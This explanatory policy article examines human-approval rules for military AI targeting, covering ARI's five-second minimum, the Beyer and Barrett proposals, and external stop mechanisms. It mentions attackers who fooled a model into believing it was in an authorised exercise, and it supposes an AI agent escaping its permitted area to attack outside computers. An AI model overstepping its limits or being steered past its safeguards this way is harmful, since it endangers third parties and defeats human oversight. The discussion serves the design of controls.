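On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon hadn't released their findings by the time of the hearing. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter citing press reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data, which nobody has independently established. Whether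 or not AI played a part, the school had been there for several years and had its own website, so nothing about the target required a decision in seconds.

Mobile targets are harder to classify. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, and if it escapes, it may fire later. That deadline is real, but it leaves more time than a missile already in flight does.

The commission opened the hearing with a case of human restraint. In Kirkuk in 2004, Army squad leader Nick Ellison saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison's judgement depended on seeing the man's face, which an operator looking at a symbol on a screen can't do. The example is therefore as much an argument for giving the decision-maker better information as for requiring human approval.

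Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. He also said AI could help verify intelligence and rank incoming drones and missiles. The House version of the defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

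### Would five seconds be enough?

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Its fuller paper would let commanders waive the minimum if they notified Congress. Defences against munitions already in flight would be exempt.

The figure comes partly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about 3 seconds couldn't understand even the basics of the situation, and they continued to improve with more time, up to about 7 seconds. The group takes its upper limit from combat research in which a 10-second delay in updating positions made identification less effective.

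Neither comparison is close. Drivers can see the road and have usually had plenty of practice, while a weapon's operator may see only the machine's interpretation. The combat research was about outdated information on a display. An operator who thinks for ten seconds while the display keeps updating doesn't have that problem, so the result isn't a good reason to keep the window short.

The proposal also relies on a doubtful account of the Tornado shootdown. In that account, the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the target and hitting it, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute just to decide. To cover the 16 miles reported by The Times in ten seconds, an interceptor would have needed an average speed of more than seven times the speed of sound, even if the crew had launched it at the moment of detection. If the crew had a minute and still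 made the mistake, the case for five seconds is weaker. ARI accepts that time isn't enough without training, a display that explains the recommendation and commanders who expect operators to question it.

A five-second countdown could still give an operator time to cancel an unintended command. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director may have meant only to prepare the launchers. A countdown would have shown that a launch was coming, and someone who never meant to fire can cancel without investigating the target. Checking whether the machine has identified the target correctly usually takes longer.

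The rule would also need to limit how many decisions one person handles. If a system recommends 20 targets at once and starts a separate five-second countdown for each, it meets the minimum but leaves the operator a quarter of a second per target.

It is also unclear what would happen if nobody answered. ARI says that under the rule, systems would normally operate semi-autonomously, waiting for approval. But it also describes the five seconds as a chance to intervene, which sounds more like time to veto an attack that would otherwise go ahead. Congress would have to choose, because an overloaded operator's silence would stop the attack under the first reading and allow it under the second.

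### Who decides what is time-critical?

Two other proposals from 2026 exempt defensive weapons in different ways. In June Representative Tom Barrett offered the narrower one, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). In July Representative Don Beyer and colleagues from both parties introduced the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives.

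| Proposal | Main requirement | What falls outside it | Who can waive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARI | Five seconds before a lethal attack | Time-critical defences | Commanders, with notice to Congress |
| Beyer bill | A responsible person, and human oversight or approval of lethal use | Missile defence and other systems that intercept weapons | Nobody |
| Barrett amendment | Human judgement in offensive lethal force | Defensive force | The defence secretary |

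The Beyer bill's exemption depends on the type of system, not on how much time there is to act. A missile-defence system would be exempt whether its crew had ten seconds or ten minutes. Patriot is a missile-defence system, so the exemption would arguably have covered both 2003 shootdowns.

An exemption based on the target has a similar weakness. ARI's minimum would apply to attacks on people and platforms, such as aircraft, but not to the interception of munitions. Patriot's computer classified both friendly aircraft as missiles. If the same computer decides which rule applies, an aircraft it mistakes for a missile also loses the protection of the minimum.

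For its first five years, the Beyer bill would also require users of non-exempt systems to verify each target with a second source, or with data that didn't come only from AI. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked this kind of check. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress how much the rules had delayed or prevented the use of force, but not how many of the prevented attacks would have been mistakes, so the rules could seem to have only drawbacks.

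A better test would use measured times. The military would show how much time each kind of threat leaves for a human decision after subtracting detection and the interceptor's flight, and an independent tester would check the result. Britain's nuclear regulator already asks for similar evidence when a plant's owner wants to rely on operators in the first half-hour of an accident. A combat commander might still need a waiver for an unexpected threat. But it would be risky to leave the general definition to commanders, because they see the harm from a missed attack at once and may not learn of a wrongful strike until much later.

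Anthropic and the Pentagon have also argued over who controls the safety restrictions on Anthropic's technology. According to ARI, the Pentagon wanted full use of the technology, while Anthropic wanted to keep the restrictions, and the company sued in March 2026. The dispute, as ARI describes it, doesn't help settle how many seconds an operator needs.

### Stopping an AI system quickly

Letting an AI system act quickly is different from letting a simple mechanism stop it quickly. The Modern War Institute commentary proposes a check outside the AI that applies when the AI tries to act. Before a serious action, the check would wait for a person's approval and abort the action if none came within a set time. The AI could still act alone when the stakes were low and the result reversible, for example when collecting more sensor data.

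Putting the check outside the AI protects the check from some kinds of deception. The attackers in the 2025 intrusion convinced the model that it was taking part in an authorised exercise, and they might have fooled a safeguard inside the model the same way. An external check only has to establish whether a valid approval exists, which is much easier to test than the AI's reasoning.

The commentary also recommends that the system hand control to a person when its inputs become less trustworthy. This is harder, because a learned system's output can be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. A check that aborts without approval suits an attack on a building much better than the interception of a warhead, where doing nothing lets the warhead through.

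Checking each action separately isn't enough, because a series of steps that each look harmless can cause harm together. Price bands have a similar gap, since a stock can fall a long way without falling fast enough to trigger a pause. Limiting the total number of actions an AI may take, or how many computers it may reach, would partly close this gap.

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent leaves its permitted area and starts attacking another company's computers. If staff take two days to notice, getting approval a few seconds faster makes no difference. An automatic stop could cut the agent off the first time it tried to reach an outside computer, but only if the equipment could detect the attempt.

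A needless stop would only interrupt the test. If an interruption costs $10,000 and a breach costs $10 million, stopping is better whenever the chance of a real breach is above about 0.1%, so the developer could tolerate hundreds of false stops for each real one. Engineers accept needless relay trips for much the same reason.

Switching an AI system off isn't always safe. If it is defending a network or controlling a chemical plant, a shutdown could leave the network undefended or the plant uncontrolled, and an enemy might trigger one deliberately. Designers then need a simpler backup to take over, such as fixed rules that keep the plant running at reduced output. The AI should have no way to cancel the shutdown, and people can take their time over restarting it.
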